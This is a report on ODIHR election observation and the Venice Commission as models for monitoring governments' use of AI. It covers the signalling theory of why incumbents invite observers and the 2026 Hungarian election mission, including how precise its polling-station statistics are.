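# Election observation and regional expert bodies as precedents for monitoring incumbent governments

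## What are ODIHR and the Venice Commission, and why compare them with a monitor of state AI power?

The Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR) and the Venice Commission are two European bodies that assess how well governments follow democratic rules. ODIHR belongs to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and sends observers to elections. The Venice Commission belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, and publishes legal assessments of constitutions and laws. Both began work around the end of the Cold War. They often assess the conduct of an incumbent, meaning the government or leader in office, and the incumbent usually has a stake in the findings.

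Any monitor of governments has difficulty being both admitted by the government and believed by others. An election observer needs a visa, a permit to enter polling stations and officials who will answer questions, and the incumbent controls all of these. The observer also needs the opposition, the voters and foreign governments to believe the report, and they may well ask whether the monitor went easy on the host in exchange for access. Observing elections is especially delicate because states long treated them as purely domestic business. In *International Influences on Elections in New Multiparty States*, a survey of the research, Kelley (2012) describes elections as traditionally "a hallmark of sovereignty", though she traces foreign involvement back to at least 1857, when a European commission observed elections in Moldavia and Wallachia, the principalities that later formed Romania.

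Anyone who tried to monitor a government's use of artificial intelligence would meet the same difficulty. AI-enabled power is the control over people or institutions that a government gains by using AI, for example in surveillance, policing, administration or the armed forces. Suppose an interior ministry links street cameras to face-recognition software to find missing children. An official can later load a different list of faces, and the same cameras will identify people who attended an opposition rally. The cameras look the same from the street, and everyone who knows about the change works for the incumbent. One response would be a standing monitor that returns every year, since an inspection before the change would have found nothing wrong. ODIHR has begun to publish on AI, with a November 2025 study of its implications for individual autonomy, social life and democracy. But this report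 looks at ODIHR and the Venice Commission because they have a much longer record of judging incumbents who had the means to refuse them.

### The OSCE and its political commitments

The OSCE has 57 members, which it calls participating States. They include the United States and Canada, nearly all of Europe, Russia, the former Soviet republics of the Caucasus and Central Asia, and Mongolia. This unusual mix dates from the Cold War, when the OSCE's predecessor, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), was one of the few places where the Eastern bloc, the West and the neutral countries talked regularly. The CSCE's founding text, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, sets out ten principles for how states should behave towards one another and their own citizens, including respect for human rights. According to ODIHR's introduction to its collection of OSCE commitments, this was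 the first time a regional security agreement had put human rights on the same footing as military and economic questions.

A different state chairs the organisation each year. Ambassadors meet weekly in Vienna as the Permanent Council, and foreign ministers meet once a year. As the OSCE explains in its factsheet, the states decide by consensus at every level, so an objection from any participating State, whether Monaco or Russia, blocks a decision.

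Consensus helps a monitor because an incumbent cannot easily call a commitment foreign when its own state accepted it, even if it dislikes what an earlier government promised. ODIHR measures governments only against standards their states have accepted, and states that joined late had to accept all existing commitments on entry. Janez Lenarčič, then ODIHR's director, concluded in his foreword to the collection that nobody had imposed these values on anybody.

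These promises are political commitments, which states make to one another without a treaty. ODIHR stresses that they are still binding, because the distinction is "between legal and political, and not between binding and non-binding". A treaty normally goes through long negotiation and then ratification by each state, and a state may attach reservations that exempt it from particular clauses. An OSCE commitment skips those steps and applies to all participating States as soon as they agree on it. In the early 1990s, when violations of minority rights were increasing, this allowed the states to quickly draft standards on national minorities, which later served as the basis for a Council of Europe treaty. The drawback is that no court enforces OSCE commitments, so a citizen can cite one to her government but cannot sue over it.

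The OSCE argues that because leaders sign its commitments at the highest political level, they have an authority "arguably as strong as any legal statute". This is the organisation's assessment of itself, and it is hard to accept in full, since courts normally enforce statutes. The history of the Final Act is better evidence that the commitments carry weight. The signatories agreed to publish the text widely at home, and dissidents in the Eastern bloc took its promises seriously. The Helsinki groups and Charter 77, the Czechoslovak human rights movement, used it as their reference, and ODIHR credits them with a part in the fall of Communist rule. Institutional pride may colour that claim, but people whose governments had no intention of honouring the text still found it worth citing.

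The OSCE itself also lacks legal status under international law, so its staff have trouble with ordinary tasks such as signing contracts and buying equipment. In 1993 Russia proposed turning what was then a conference into an international organisation with legal status, but the participating States did not adopt the proposal. They adopted a narrower decision on legal capacity, privileges and immunities, which only about a quarter of them have implemented. Immunities protect an organisation's staff from arrest and lawsuits over their official work, which matters when their job may include criticising their host. A working group looked for a remedy until 2022 and produced four options.

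### ODIHR and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly

ODIHR is based in Warsaw and, according to its *About us* page, employs about 150 people from over 30 countries. It is best known for observing elections, but it also reviews legislation, trains police and other officials, and supports civil society groups. Its 1992 mandate from the states is to "assist" them in respecting human rights, abiding by the rule of law and building democratic institutions, and the office still describes much of its work as support. Its observers rely on a more specific promise the states made in Copenhagen in 1990 to invite foreign observers to their elections.

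According to the OSCE, the participating States approve ODIHR's core budget every year, and donors supplement it with voluntary contributions. Since approval requires consensus, the governments that ODIHR observes have a say over that budget.

The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly also observes elections and sometimes appears alongside ODIHR after them. Its more than 300 members are sitting legislators from national parliaments, and by the OSCE's count they have observed elections in more than 30 countries. Ilkka Kanerva, a past president of the Assembly, argued that people who have fought elections bring credibility and expertise to the task. He has a point, since candidates know from experience what pressure on a campaign looks like. But legislators also have parties and, in many cases, governments to support at home, as well as reasons to stay on good terms with colleagues abroad, whereas ODIHR's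 staff are officials without constituencies.

### The Council of Europe and the Venice Commission

The Council of Europe, based in Strasbourg, has 46 member states. It is older than the European Union and separate from it. It works mainly through treaties, and the Council of Europe's *Key facts* reports that more than 200 of them are legally binding. The most important is the European Convention on Human Rights, which a court in Strasbourg applies. The Council's Committee of Ministers, made up of the members' foreign ministers or their representatives, supervises how states carry out the court's judgments. By the Council's count, the Committee has overseen 25,000 judgments and decisions.

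The European Court of Human Rights has upheld electoral rights under the Convention, as Kelley notes, so a candidate whom the authorities wrongly remove from the ballot can bring a case against the state there once the domestic courts have failed her. If she relies on an OSCE commitment instead, she can only argue that the state broke it, and observers may mention her case in their report.

The Venice Commission, officially the European Commission for Democracy through Law, is part of this treaty-based organisation but has no binding powers of its own. Its statute, in the Council of Europe's *Resolution Res(2002)3* (2002), makes it "an independent consultative body". It mainly issues opinions, which are published legal assessments of laws or constitutional changes. An opinion typically compares the text with European standards and the practice of other member states, then recommends changes.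 If the government produces a new draft, the Commission may write a follow-up opinion that assesses the revision against its earlier advice.

Each member state appoints one expert and one substitute for a four-year term. The experts serve in their individual capacity and may not accept instructions. Under the statute, a state can replace its member during a term only if the member resigns or the Commission finds that the person is no longer able or qualified to serve. A government that dislikes its expert's vote therefore has to wait until the term ends to appoint someone else. This protects members during their term, but some of them hold public office. The Venice Commission's *Individual members* list includes an emeritus professor for Andorra, but also the president of Algeria's constitutional court and, for Armenia, the chair of a parliamentary committee. The Commission adopts its texts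 collectively in plenary sessions in Venice, four times a year.

The Venice Commission can write general studies and guidelines on its own initiative, but it needs a request to give an opinion on a particular country. According to its *Mandate and Founding Documents* page, that request may come from the country's authorities, the Council of Europe's political bodies or Secretary General, the European Union, or certain other international organisations. An incumbent therefore cannot prevent an opinion on its own law simply by not asking for one. Under the statute, if one state requests an opinion on a matter regarding another and the two do not agree, the question goes to the Committee of Ministers.

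### Founding dates and turning points

- 1949: Western European governments found the Council of Europe.
- 1975: East and West sign the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August.
- 1990: The Council of Europe sets up the Venice Commission on an Italian initiative. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The European Commission for Democracy through Law* describes the original idea as emergency constitutional engineering for countries in transition to democracy. In November the CSCE's leaders adopt the Charter of Paris, which creates an Office for Free Elections and calls for a parliamentary assembly.
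- 1991: The Office for Free Elections, the future ODIHR, opens in Warsaw in the spring with two international staff, according to OSCE's *ODIHR* anniversary account. At first it mainly helps states to exchange information about elections.
- 1992: The Parliamentary Assembly holds its first annual session in Budapest in July, as OSCE's *CSCE Parliamentary Assembly set up* records. The states widen the Warsaw office's mandate from elections to human rights and democratic institutions generally, while the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia are breaking up.
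- 1995: The CSCE takes the name OSCE on 1 January. The states expressly leave the status of their commitments unchanged.
- 2002: A revised statute lets countries outside the Council of Europe join the Venice Commission as full members. Fifteen of its 61 members now come from outside the Council.
- 2013: The United States becomes a full member of the Commission in April.
- 2022: Russia ceases to be a member of the Commission on 23 March, a month after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Belarus loses its associate status for the time being. The dates come from VOTA, an electoral database with ties to the Commission.
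- 2026: The United States announces in January that it will leave the Commission. In early December the Venice Commission's *United States of America* page still names an American member, the law professor David Kaye, and lists no opinion on the country.

Russia and the United States both remain participating States of the OSCE, so each can still block its decisions. This affected the organisation in 2026. At a meeting of foreign ministers in Lugano in December, Ignazio Cassis, the Swiss foreign minister and that year's chair, announced that the states had agreed budgets for 2026 and 2027 after several years of deadlock. They had not agreed on a chair for 2027, and Cassis warned that the OSCE would be paralysed without one, according to *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says* (2026), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

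### Watching an event, reading a law

ODIHR sends observers to a country to follow an election campaign, the voting and the count. The election takes place on a known date in thousands of polling stations, and observers who are not there cannot see it later. ODIHR therefore needs the incumbent's co-operation both before its observers arrive and during the weeks they spend in the country.

The Venice Commission works mainly by reading laws. Laws have to be public for citizens to obey them, so the Commission can obtain its main evidence without anyone's permission. It also speaks to the authorities and to others in the country, and it presents this dialogue as one of its strengths, but it can still read the law if a government refuses to talk. However, the text of a law is limited evidence of what happens in practice. Officials can stuff ballot boxes under an excellent electoral code, and judges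 can come under private pressure even where the law on judges is well drafted.

The two bodies' work overlaps. ODIHR reviews election laws as well as observing elections, and it has a special status at the Venice Commission. But the difference between reviewing laws and observing conduct still determines what an incumbent can hide. In the case of the interior ministry's cameras, a lawyer in Strasbourg could read the face recognition statute and point out that it sets no limit on whose faces the police may search for. Finding out whose faces the software looked for last Saturday would require access to the building, or at least to the logs.

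Neither body can compel a government to act or punish it for refusing. ODIHR cannot annul an election, and the Venice Commission cannot strike down a law. Their findings take effect through other people, such as a donor who makes aid conditional on a better election, a domestic court that cites an opinion, or an opposition that carries the report into the next campaign. Kelley treats public shaming and conditional aid as separate ways of changing the consequences a government faces for a bad election, and legal advice as another route of influence with its own mechanisms. She found little research on legal advice, most of it case studies.

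## Why do governments invite observers who may criticise them?

Most governments let foreign observers watch their elections, even though a critical report can lose an incumbent foreign aid and standing abroad and bring protesters onto the streets. Hyde (2011) found in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* that foreign observers attended more than 80 percent of the world's elections in 2006. A government that plans to cheat has reason to keep observers away, yet Vladimir Putin, Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia were among the autocrats who sought reputable ones. The OSCE's participating States have promised to invite observers, which accounts for some of these invitations, but the practice began decades before that promise and far from Europe, so there must be other reasons too.

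### What the participating States promised

The promise dates from a meeting in Copenhagen from 5 to 29 June 1990, a few months after Communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe. CSCE (1990), the meeting's full document, lists the Soviet Union and the United States among the participants.

In paragraph 8 of the CSCE's *Document of the Copenhagen Meeting of the Conference on the Human Dimension* (1990), the participating states agree that observers, "both foreign and domestic, can enhance the electoral process". "Human dimension" is the organisation's name for its work on human rights and democracy. The states therefore invite observers from any other participating state, and from "any appropriate private institutions and organizations who may wish to do so", to observe their national elections "to the extent permitted by law". For elections below the national level, such as those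 for mayors or regional councils, the states promise only to "endeavour to facilitate similar access". Observers undertake not to interfere.

The states wrote "invite" in the present tense. Kelley's 2008 article *Assessing the Complex Evolution of Norms* calls this a standing invitation that effectively obliged them to accept observers in future. On that reading, a government that turns observers away has broken its word even if it made no promise about that particular election.

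The wording still lets an unwilling government limit observation. It sets no deadline for the invitation, so one that arrives a week before the vote arguably complies, although observers will have missed candidate registration and most of the campaign. It sets no minimum number of observers and does not mention visas, accreditation or access to the count. A government can dispute whether a private organisation is "appropriate". Because access extends only as far as the law permits, a parliament can narrow it by changing the law.

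At a meeting in Moscow in October 1991, the states answered the objection that elections are a domestic matter. They declared that their human dimension commitments were "matters of direct and legitimate concern to all participating states" and no longer exclusively the internal affairs of the state concerned.

Neither text contains a promise to act on what observers find. The states added one at their Istanbul summit in November 1999, when their leaders signed the Charter for European Security (OSCE, 1999). In paragraph 25, reprinted in the OSCE's compilation of election commitments, they undertake to invite ODIHR and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly and "to follow up promptly" ODIHR's election assessment and recommendations. ODIHR later named its public database of recommendations "Paragraph 25". In its guidance on follow-up, ODIHR argues that observation "is not an end in itself" and warns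 that the shortcomings will probably grow if governments ignore the recommendations. But the leaders set no deadline and did not define following up, so a government that holds a round table on the recommendations and changes nothing can still claim to have kept its promise.

### How observation spread

Hyde assembled data on 1,759 national elections in 157 independent states between 1960 and 2006. She checked whether an official foreign delegation had observed each one, using the records of the organisations that send observers and, from 1978, searches of news reports. She counted every such delegation, including those with a reputation for approving any election, so her figures measure how common observation was but are a poor guide to its quality.

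Governments asked for observers before international organisations were willing to send them. In 1957 José Figueres, the president of Costa Rica, asked the United Nations to suggest observers for the following February's election, which he wanted to make an example to the Americas. The UN and the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body for the western hemisphere, declined to send official missions. Later in 1958 they also turned down a request from Fulgencio Batista, the Cuban dictator, who was losing American support and fighting Fidel Castro's rebels. Costa Rica's 1962 election is usually counted as the first in a sovereign state to have international observers. For years afterwards, a mission typically consisted of one or two people who spent election day in the capital and rarely criticised anything. Hyde found no observed elections between 1973 and 1976.

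Election observation grew suddenly. Kelley counted missions by eighteen major organisations to countries that were not yet established democracies. The missions covered fewer than 10 percent of these countries' elections on average between 1975 and 1987, then 28 percent in 1989, 44 percent in 1990 and 81.5 percent in 2004.

Before 1989, nearly all the governments that invited observers were allies of the United States. The exceptions were Nicaragua, a Soviet ally, and three non-aligned former British colonies, Guyana, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Between 1989 and 1994, Bulgaria, Mongolia, Mozambique and Russia also invited observers, as did newly independent states such as Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Invitations increased first in Latin America, then abruptly in Europe and Africa around 1990 and more gradually in Asia. They remained least common in the Middle East and North Africa.

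Observers increasingly went where people had most reason to doubt the government. Transitional governments take over after a period of undemocratic rule to organise a vote. Hyde found that observers attended 23 percent of the elections they ran before 1988, 85 percent afterwards and all of them after 1995. People had concerns about fraud before about 40 percent of elections in the developing world, a share that barely changed over the decades. By 2006 observers attended almost all of these elections too.

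### Hyde's signalling argument

Hyde's explanation borrows from the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. The seller knows whether a car is sound but the buyer does not, so the buyer offers a price that allows for the risk of a bad one. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, leaving mostly bad cars for sale. The seller of a good car therefore needs proof of quality, such as a warranty, that would be expensive for the seller of a bad car to copy.

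Governments have a similar problem with foreign donors and allies. Hyde distinguishes "true democrats", who follow the rules and leave office if they lose, from "pseudo-democrats", who hold elections but cheat if necessary and don't give up power willingly. Both promise a fair election, and outsiders cannot easily tell them apart.

1. Powerful states begin to favour governments they believe to be democratic, with aid, trade, membership of international organisations or simply prestige. Hyde calls the extra support a "democracy premium". It does not have to outweigh every other interest. It only has to be large enough for a government to want it.
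2. Honest incumbents look for a way to prove themselves. They could prove it by losing an election and leaving, but they would rather not lose. Inviting observers is cheaper, since an honest incumbent risks only some irritation at home over foreign meddling, which Hyde calls a sovereignty cost.
3. Donors notice that the governments that invite observers tend to be the better ones, and start to treat a favourable report as evidence.
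4. Dishonest incumbents copy the invitation. They may be able to hide the cheating, or move it to stages that observers are less likely to criticise. It costs them more than it costs honest incumbents, because they have to pay for the concealment and may still be caught.
5. Once nearly all honest governments invite observers, outsiders assume that a government that refuses has something to hide. Dishonest incumbents now lose by refusing as well, and many of them carry on inviting observers even when they expect a bad report.

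In the last step, the practice becomes an international norm, a shared expectation about how a certain kind of state should behave. This can happen without anyone campaigning for it. Dishonest incumbents helped create the norm by inviting observers, which made refusal look suspicious and left them worse off.

Iran's 2009 election illustrates this expectation. The government had not invited observers, and when reporters asked Barack Obama about the result, he noted their absence and said nobody could be definite about what had happened at the polling stations. Fifty years earlier, hardly anyone would have drawn that conclusion, because almost no country had observers.

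The argument applies only where outsiders are unsure whether a government is democratic. A one-party state such as North Korea would convince nobody by inviting observers, and Hyde argues that established democracies initially had nothing to prove. The argument can also stop applying to a country. Chile invited observers in 1988 and 1989, at the end of General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, but was later so widely regarded as a democracy that outsiders stopped expecting it to invite them.

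### A worked example

Suppose an incumbent gains 100 from a favourable report, loses 150 if caught cheating, and loses 5 from annoyance at home over inviting foreign observers. These numbers are invented, and the units could be anything an incumbent values. For simplicity, suppose also that the incumbent wins either way. An honest incumbent is never caught, so an invitation brings a net gain of 100 − 5 = 95.

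Whether a cheating incumbent gains from inviting observers depends on how likely they are to detect the cheating. If they detect it 30 percent of the time, the incumbent has a 70 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 30 percent chance of losing 150. The expected payoff is 70 − 45 − 5 = 20, which is better than the zero from refusing when nobody objects. If better observers detect the cheating 70 percent of the time, the expected payoff falls to 30 − 105 − 5 = −80. The incumbent would then rather refuse, unless refusing has also come to carry a heavy penalty.

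| Situation | Cheating incumbent invites | Cheating incumbent refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak observers, refusal costs nothing | +20 | 0 | Invite |
| Better observers, refusal costs nothing | −80 | 0 | Refuse |
| Better observers, refusal costs 90 | −80 | −90 | Invite |

In the last row, the incumbent expects to lose by inviting observers but invites them anyway. With these numbers, a cheating incumbent who can refuse without penalty will accept a risk of detection of up to 38 percent. When the penalty for refusing is 90, the limit rises to 74 percent. Observers can therefore become much stricter without losing their invitations, provided outsiders continue to punish refusal. If that punishment disappears, stricter observers will get fewer invitations from the governments that most need watching.

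The example also shows that Hyde's model depends on observers who catch some cheating but not all of it. If observers never caught anyone, their approval would carry no information and donors would have no reason to reward it. If they always caught cheating, a cheating incumbent could not win their approval and would invite them only if refusing did it more harm than being caught.

### Norms or rewards?

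Kelley agrees with much of this, including that honest governments had good reason to invite observers, that their invitations made refusing look like an admission of cheating, and that cheating governments then invited observers too. But she disagrees with Hyde about where the norm came from. Hyde sees it as an unintended result of governments pursuing outside benefits. Kelley holds that people who believed in democratic rights argued for observation, and that earlier norms made it possible for them to do so.

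In Kelley's account, UN supervision of votes in colonies had already linked self-determination with outside scrutiny, and human rights treaties had established a right to take part in genuine elections. The campaign against apartheid weakened the idea that a state's treatment of its own people was no one else's concern. She traces the argument through a long series of paired UN General Assembly resolutions, one supporting genuine elections and the other stressing sovereignty and non-interference. The elections resolution gained votes while the sovereignty resolution lost them, and by 2003 the sponsors of the sovereignty resolution had dropped "non-interference" from its title.

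Kelley argues that the end of the Cold War then turned a contested idea into common practice. Western governments no longer had to put stability in allied countries before elections there, and many poorer governments lost patrons who had paid them for picking a side. International sanctions to promote democracy rose sharply in 1991 and 1992. After Alberto Fujimori seized extra powers in Peru in 1992, donors cut aid, and he held parliamentary elections and invited observers.

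Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Kelley found that countries with observed elections in 1990 rose by an average of 6.3 points on Polity, a scale of how democratic a country's institutions are, while those with observed elections in 1992 rose by only 2.2. This suggests that honest governments went first and less honest ones followed, as both scholars expect. Many governments invited observers and cheated anyway, so they cannot have acted purely from belief in fair elections. That fits Kelley's account, in which governments sought legitimacy for practical as well as moral reasons.

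The early history distinguishes the explanations better, and it favours Hyde's. Costa Rica asked for observers and international organisations refused. The UN kept declining invitations from sovereign states until 1990, on the ground that observation would violate sovereignty. Jimmy Carter, the former American president who became the best-known election observer, was at first reluctant to take part. If campaigners had created the practice, they should instead have been pressing reluctant governments to accept observers.

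Hyde goes further and argues that nearly all signs of campaigning for observation date from after the practice had spread widely. That is harder to accept, because on Kelley's figures observers attended fewer than one election in ten until 1987, and the rapid growth came when Western governments were campaigning hard. In 1989 the United States and the United Kingdom called for free elections with outside observers in every CSCE state, and James Baker, the American secretary of state, pressed the proposal at Copenhagen a year later. So states in the OSCE region did deliberately argue for the norm and write it down. But rewards for democracy were rising at the same time, so the timing cannot show whether the campaigning or the rewards mattered more.

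Hyde also tested her argument statistically on elections from 1991 to 2005. When a government's commitment to democracy was in doubt, for instance because it was holding the country's first multiparty election, the estimated probability of observers was 43 percentage points higher. This strongly supports the idea that governments invite observers to settle doubts. The evidence on rewards is weaker. Hyde had no direct measure of what leaders expected to gain, so she used the share of a country's foreign aid that donors spent on democracy and governance. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of that share raised the probability by only about 4 points. Leaders may care more about trade or prestige, which the measure misses. The tests also don't measure campaigning, so they cannot rule out Kelley's account.

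Kelley herself gives a good reason to doubt that norms were enough. Governments had signed treaties on human rights generally as well as on elections, yet by 2004 only fifty had issued standing invitations to the UN's human rights investigators. She asks why election monitoring flourished when other kinds of monitoring did not. Hyde's answer would be that donors rewarded governments for holding observed elections.

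Rewards explain less about why established democracies invite observers. ODIHR observed elections in the United States from 2002, and by 2009 it had also done so in France, Switzerland, Finland and Canada, among others. These governments had no aid to gain by inviting observers, and there were few doubts about their elections. Hyde's explanation is that Western states accepted observation in response to complaints of hypocrisy from governments such as those of Russia and Belarus. On this account, they were protecting an existing norm. An official in Austria, explaining why the OSCE would observe the country's 2010 election, called it "a routine act".

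### What happens when the rewards shrink

Hyde predicts that if powerful states stop valuing democracy, the norm will weaken and pseudo-democrats will be the first to stop inviting observers. To see why, suppose everything outsiders control in the worked example falls to a fifth of its earlier value. Approval is then worth 20, being caught −30 and refusing −18, while annoyance at home stays at −5. With a 70 percent chance of detection, a cheating incumbent gets 6 − 21 − 5 = −20 from inviting observers and −18 from refusing, and so refuses. An honest incumbent still gets 15 from inviting them.

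Observers would then lose access to the elections where they are most needed, while still receiving invitations from governments with little to hide. Refusal would become a more reliable sign of cheating just as the penalty for refusing shrank. A critical report can also encourage protesters at home, whether or not donors are paying attention, so an incumbent who fears protesters more than donors may refuse even sooner.

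Countries where rewards never depended much on elections provide some evidence for this. Egypt received American support for strategic reasons, and in 2005 Hosni Mubarak's government refused observers for its presidential election despite American pressure. Hyde found that countries receiving more American military aid were less likely to invite observers, as her argument implies, but this result rests largely on two unusual cases, Egypt and Israel, and changes when she leaves them out.

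Incumbents also have options other than refusing observers outright. Kelley points out that as more organisations began to send observers, even autocrats could expect to find one to their liking. An incumbent who still wants some approval, but no longer fears the strict observers' absence, can invite a lenient group and give the strict ones late or limited access. In the OSCE region, this also lets the incumbent appear to honour paragraph 8.

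If Kelley is right about the force of norms, some governments should keep inviting observers even when the rewards fall, because they believe in observation. Her evidence that most governments believe in it is mixed, since so many cheated in front of the observers they had invited. Russia, Belarus and Georgia have each since made it impossible for ODIHR to observe at least one election. Those cases alone do not confirm Hyde's prediction, because an incumbent may also refuse observers who have become better at detecting fraud, or refuse because the next election looks harder to win. Telling these reasons apart would require knowing whether the incumbent's expected rewards had fallen before the refusal, or only the chances of a good report.

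## How does an ODIHR mission reach its findings?

An ODIHR mission starts by collecting claims from people on every side of an election. Its observers and experts then check which ones they can confirm. Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 is a good example because ODIHR published a report at each stage. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, had governed since 2010. Their main challenger was Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar.

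### Choosing the format

The Hungarian authorities invited ODIHR before the president had formally called the election. ODIHR then sent a needs assessment mission, a short visit to decide whether to observe and in what format. Two of its election advisers and one from the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly spent 15 to 19 December 2025 meeting officials, parties, journalists, civil society groups and international organisations. ODIHR (2026) reported that all of them welcomed observers, though for different reasons. Government representatives expected observation to show that the process worked well. Many of the others complained that the ruling party campaigned with state resources, and some feared vote buying and partisan officials in small, poor municipalities.

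The advisers recommended a full mission, with 18 long-term observers to follow the campaign in the regions and 200 short-term observers to watch the voting and counting. A full mission is the largest format that ODIHR describes in its *Election Observation Handbook* (2010).

| Format | Who takes part | Usual reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Full observation mission | Core team of experts, long-term observers, short-term observers | People doubt that the voting or counting will be honest |
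| Limited observation mission | Core team and long-term observers | Serious problems in polling stations are unlikely, but the campaign and preparations need watching across the country |
| Assessment mission | A small group of experts, for a few weeks at most | Parties and voters broadly trust the process, but some parts of it could be better |
| Expert team | A few specialists | One or two questions need attention, such as campaign finance or new voting technology |

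Only a full mission can produce nationwide figures on polling stations, because other types of mission visit few of them. The number of observers doesn't depend only on the size of the country. Hungary has about 8.1 million voters, yet ODIHR (2026) planned for 30 long-term and 250 short-term observers at Armenia's June 2026 election. ODIHR can afford to observe only some of the region's elections, and governments disagree about how it chooses them.

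### From complaint to finding

The mission opened on 26 February, about six weeks before the vote and five days after the official campaign began. A core team of 15 experts worked from Budapest, and 18 long-term observers moved to eight places around the country on 7 March. According to the OSCE handbook for long-term observers, their job is to gather and analyse information in their region and to prepare for the short-term observers, who arrive days before the vote. The long-term observers meet local officials, candidates and journalists, and can go back to them when something changes.

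ODIHR's treatment of the National Election Commission, which rules on complaints about the campaign, illustrates how a concern becomes a finding. In December, several people told the visiting advisers that the commission was not impartial because of how its members were chosen. ODIHR's *Interim Report* (2026), published on 27 March, still attributed this concern to the people the mission had met. By then the mission had also begun counting the commission's cases, and it reported that the commission had considered more than 100 and rejected half of them on formal grounds.

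By the day after the election, ODIHR was making the criticism in its own name. According to its *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), observers at the commission's sessions saw seven members elected by parliament regularly vote with the delegates of Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democrats. Together, these nine were a majority of the 15 voting members. Observers had to attend the sessions to discover this pattern, because the minutes gave only vote totals and the commission did not put recordings online.

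The mission also read the commission's decisions. Before election day the commission reviewed 236 complaints and appeals, and in 48 cases it ruled on the misuse of public office or state resources. It dismissed the vast majority of complaints about activities favouring the ruling party, and upheld the few about activities favouring the opposition.

The commission's reasoning is better evidence of bias than these numbers alone, since the complaints against the ruling party may have been weaker. In one case, Fidesz candidates were due to appear at forums organised by the national agricultural chamber, although they had no professional connection with it. The commission held that an invitation naming them was not enough to prove an unfair advantage, because the event had not yet taken place. It also found that the opposition had broken the rules on using children in the campaign, but made no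 such finding against Fidesz. The Supreme Court overturned 13 of the 31 commission decisions that it examined on their merits. The Constitutional Court then examined five of the Supreme Court's decisions on their merits and overturned them all, each time in favour of the ruling party.

The mission could check complaints about the media by measuring coverage. From March it monitored six television channels and six online outlets. On the private channel TV2, the government and Fidesz together received 72 percent of the coverage and Tisza 26 percent, and most of Tisza's coverage was negative. RTL and ATV, two other private channels, covered the same campaign in a broadly balanced way, so the imbalance on TV2 is hard to explain by events or by the extra coverage any government gets.

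ODIHR did not confirm everything it heard. The government alleged that Ukraine and the institutions of the European Union were interfering in the election, but presented no public evidence while the observers were there. Most of both sides' claims of interference remained unproven. Some people told the mission that the ruling party had captured the Constitutional Court, and ODIHR reported this as their allegation.

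### What a one-day visit misses

Hedy Fry, a Canadian parliamentarian, visited 14 polling stations on election day. Her *OSCE ODIHR Election Observation Mission to Hungary* (2026) describes officials who followed the rules "to the letter" and counted the ballots by hand four times. Most other observers had a similar experience.

Much of what made the election unequal happened before the observers arrived. In December 2024, parliament redrew the boundaries of more than a third of the single-member constituencies without using an independent body, and in 2025 it abolished the limit on campaign spending. Both changes are recorded in published laws, but pressure on individual voters is not. The mission received credible reports that Roma and other vulnerable people were pressured in connection with public employment schemes and social services. Observers at a polling station cannot tell by sight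 which voters fear losing a public works job if they vote the wrong way. Those who spend weeks in a region are more likely to meet someone who will tell them about such pressure, but they still depend on people being willing to talk.

### The polling-station form

On election day the number of observers rose to 389, from 47 countries. ODIHR deployed 218 of them, the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly 134 and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) 37. PACE's *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026) describes the election as the first that PACE had observed in Hungary since the country joined the Council of Europe in 1990.

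Short-term observers work in pairs of different nationalities and complete a form for each polling station. Most of the questions are factual, such as whether people marked their ballots in secret, whether officials had sealed the ballot box, and whether anyone was there without permission. At the end, the observers rate the voting overall on a scale from very good to very bad. They use separate forms for the opening of the station, the count, and the tabulation, when officials add up the results from many stations. The core team combines the answers and calculates percentages.

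In Hungary, observers watched voting in 1,431 of about 10,000 polling stations and rated it positively in 99 percent of them. But in 9 percent of stations they saw more than one person in a voting booth at the same time, and in 12 percent not every voter marked the ballot in secret. An observer who sees an elderly couple voting together may reasonably record the breach and still rate the station as good. The same box on the form also covers a man who goes into the booth with his neighbour to check how she votes. Because the overall rating depends on how serious the observers thought a problem was, the answers to factual questions are often more informative.

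#### How precise are the percentages?

Suppose observers make 1,000 visits and rate the voting as bad in 10 percent of them. If they had drawn the stations at random, the usual margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2 percentage points. The true share of bad stations would then probably lie between 8 and 12 percent. The number 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 percent, meaning that a range calculated this way would include the true share in about 95 out of 100 random samples. With the Hungarian figures, the margin for group voting would be about 1.5 points either way.

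The figures on counting are much less precise, because each pair of observers can watch only one count. Observers in Hungary saw 122 counts and rated three negatively. Even with a random sample, this would be consistent with problems in about 0.5 to 7 percent of counts, or roughly 50 to 700 stations nationwide. This imprecision matters because officials can change far more votes in one dishonest count than a voter can by breaking the secrecy of the ballot.

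ODIHR spreads its teams across the country, but each team covers an area it can drive around in a day, so the polling stations it visits are not a random sample. Remote villages take longer to reach, and parliamentarians who have only a few days are likely to stay near the larger cities. This can distort the result. If a fifth of all stations are in villages, where voting goes badly at 30 percent of them, and the rest are in towns, where it goes badly at 5 percent, the national figure is 10 percent. Observers who make only one visit in twenty to a village will report about 6 percent. More visits of the same kind would reduce the margin of error but not the distortion.

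A team's ratings also resemble each other, because nearby stations often have similar problems and the same two people judge them all. Suppose 100 teams make ten visits each and ratings within a team have a modest correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as for independent visits, and the margin of error grows from 1.9 to about 2.6 percentage points.

A visit also covers only a small part of the day. Hungarian polling stations are open for 13 hours, and a typical visit lasts around half an hour. If a party worker spends ten minutes intimidating voters at a random time, a visiting team has about a 5 percent chance of seeing any of it. If this happened in one station out of five, observers would see it on only about 1 percent of their visits. Observers in Hungary reported interference in the commissions' work in 1 percent of stations, which could mean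 that interference was very rare, or that it was brief and fairly common. These calculations assume that the party worker does not wait for the observers to leave.

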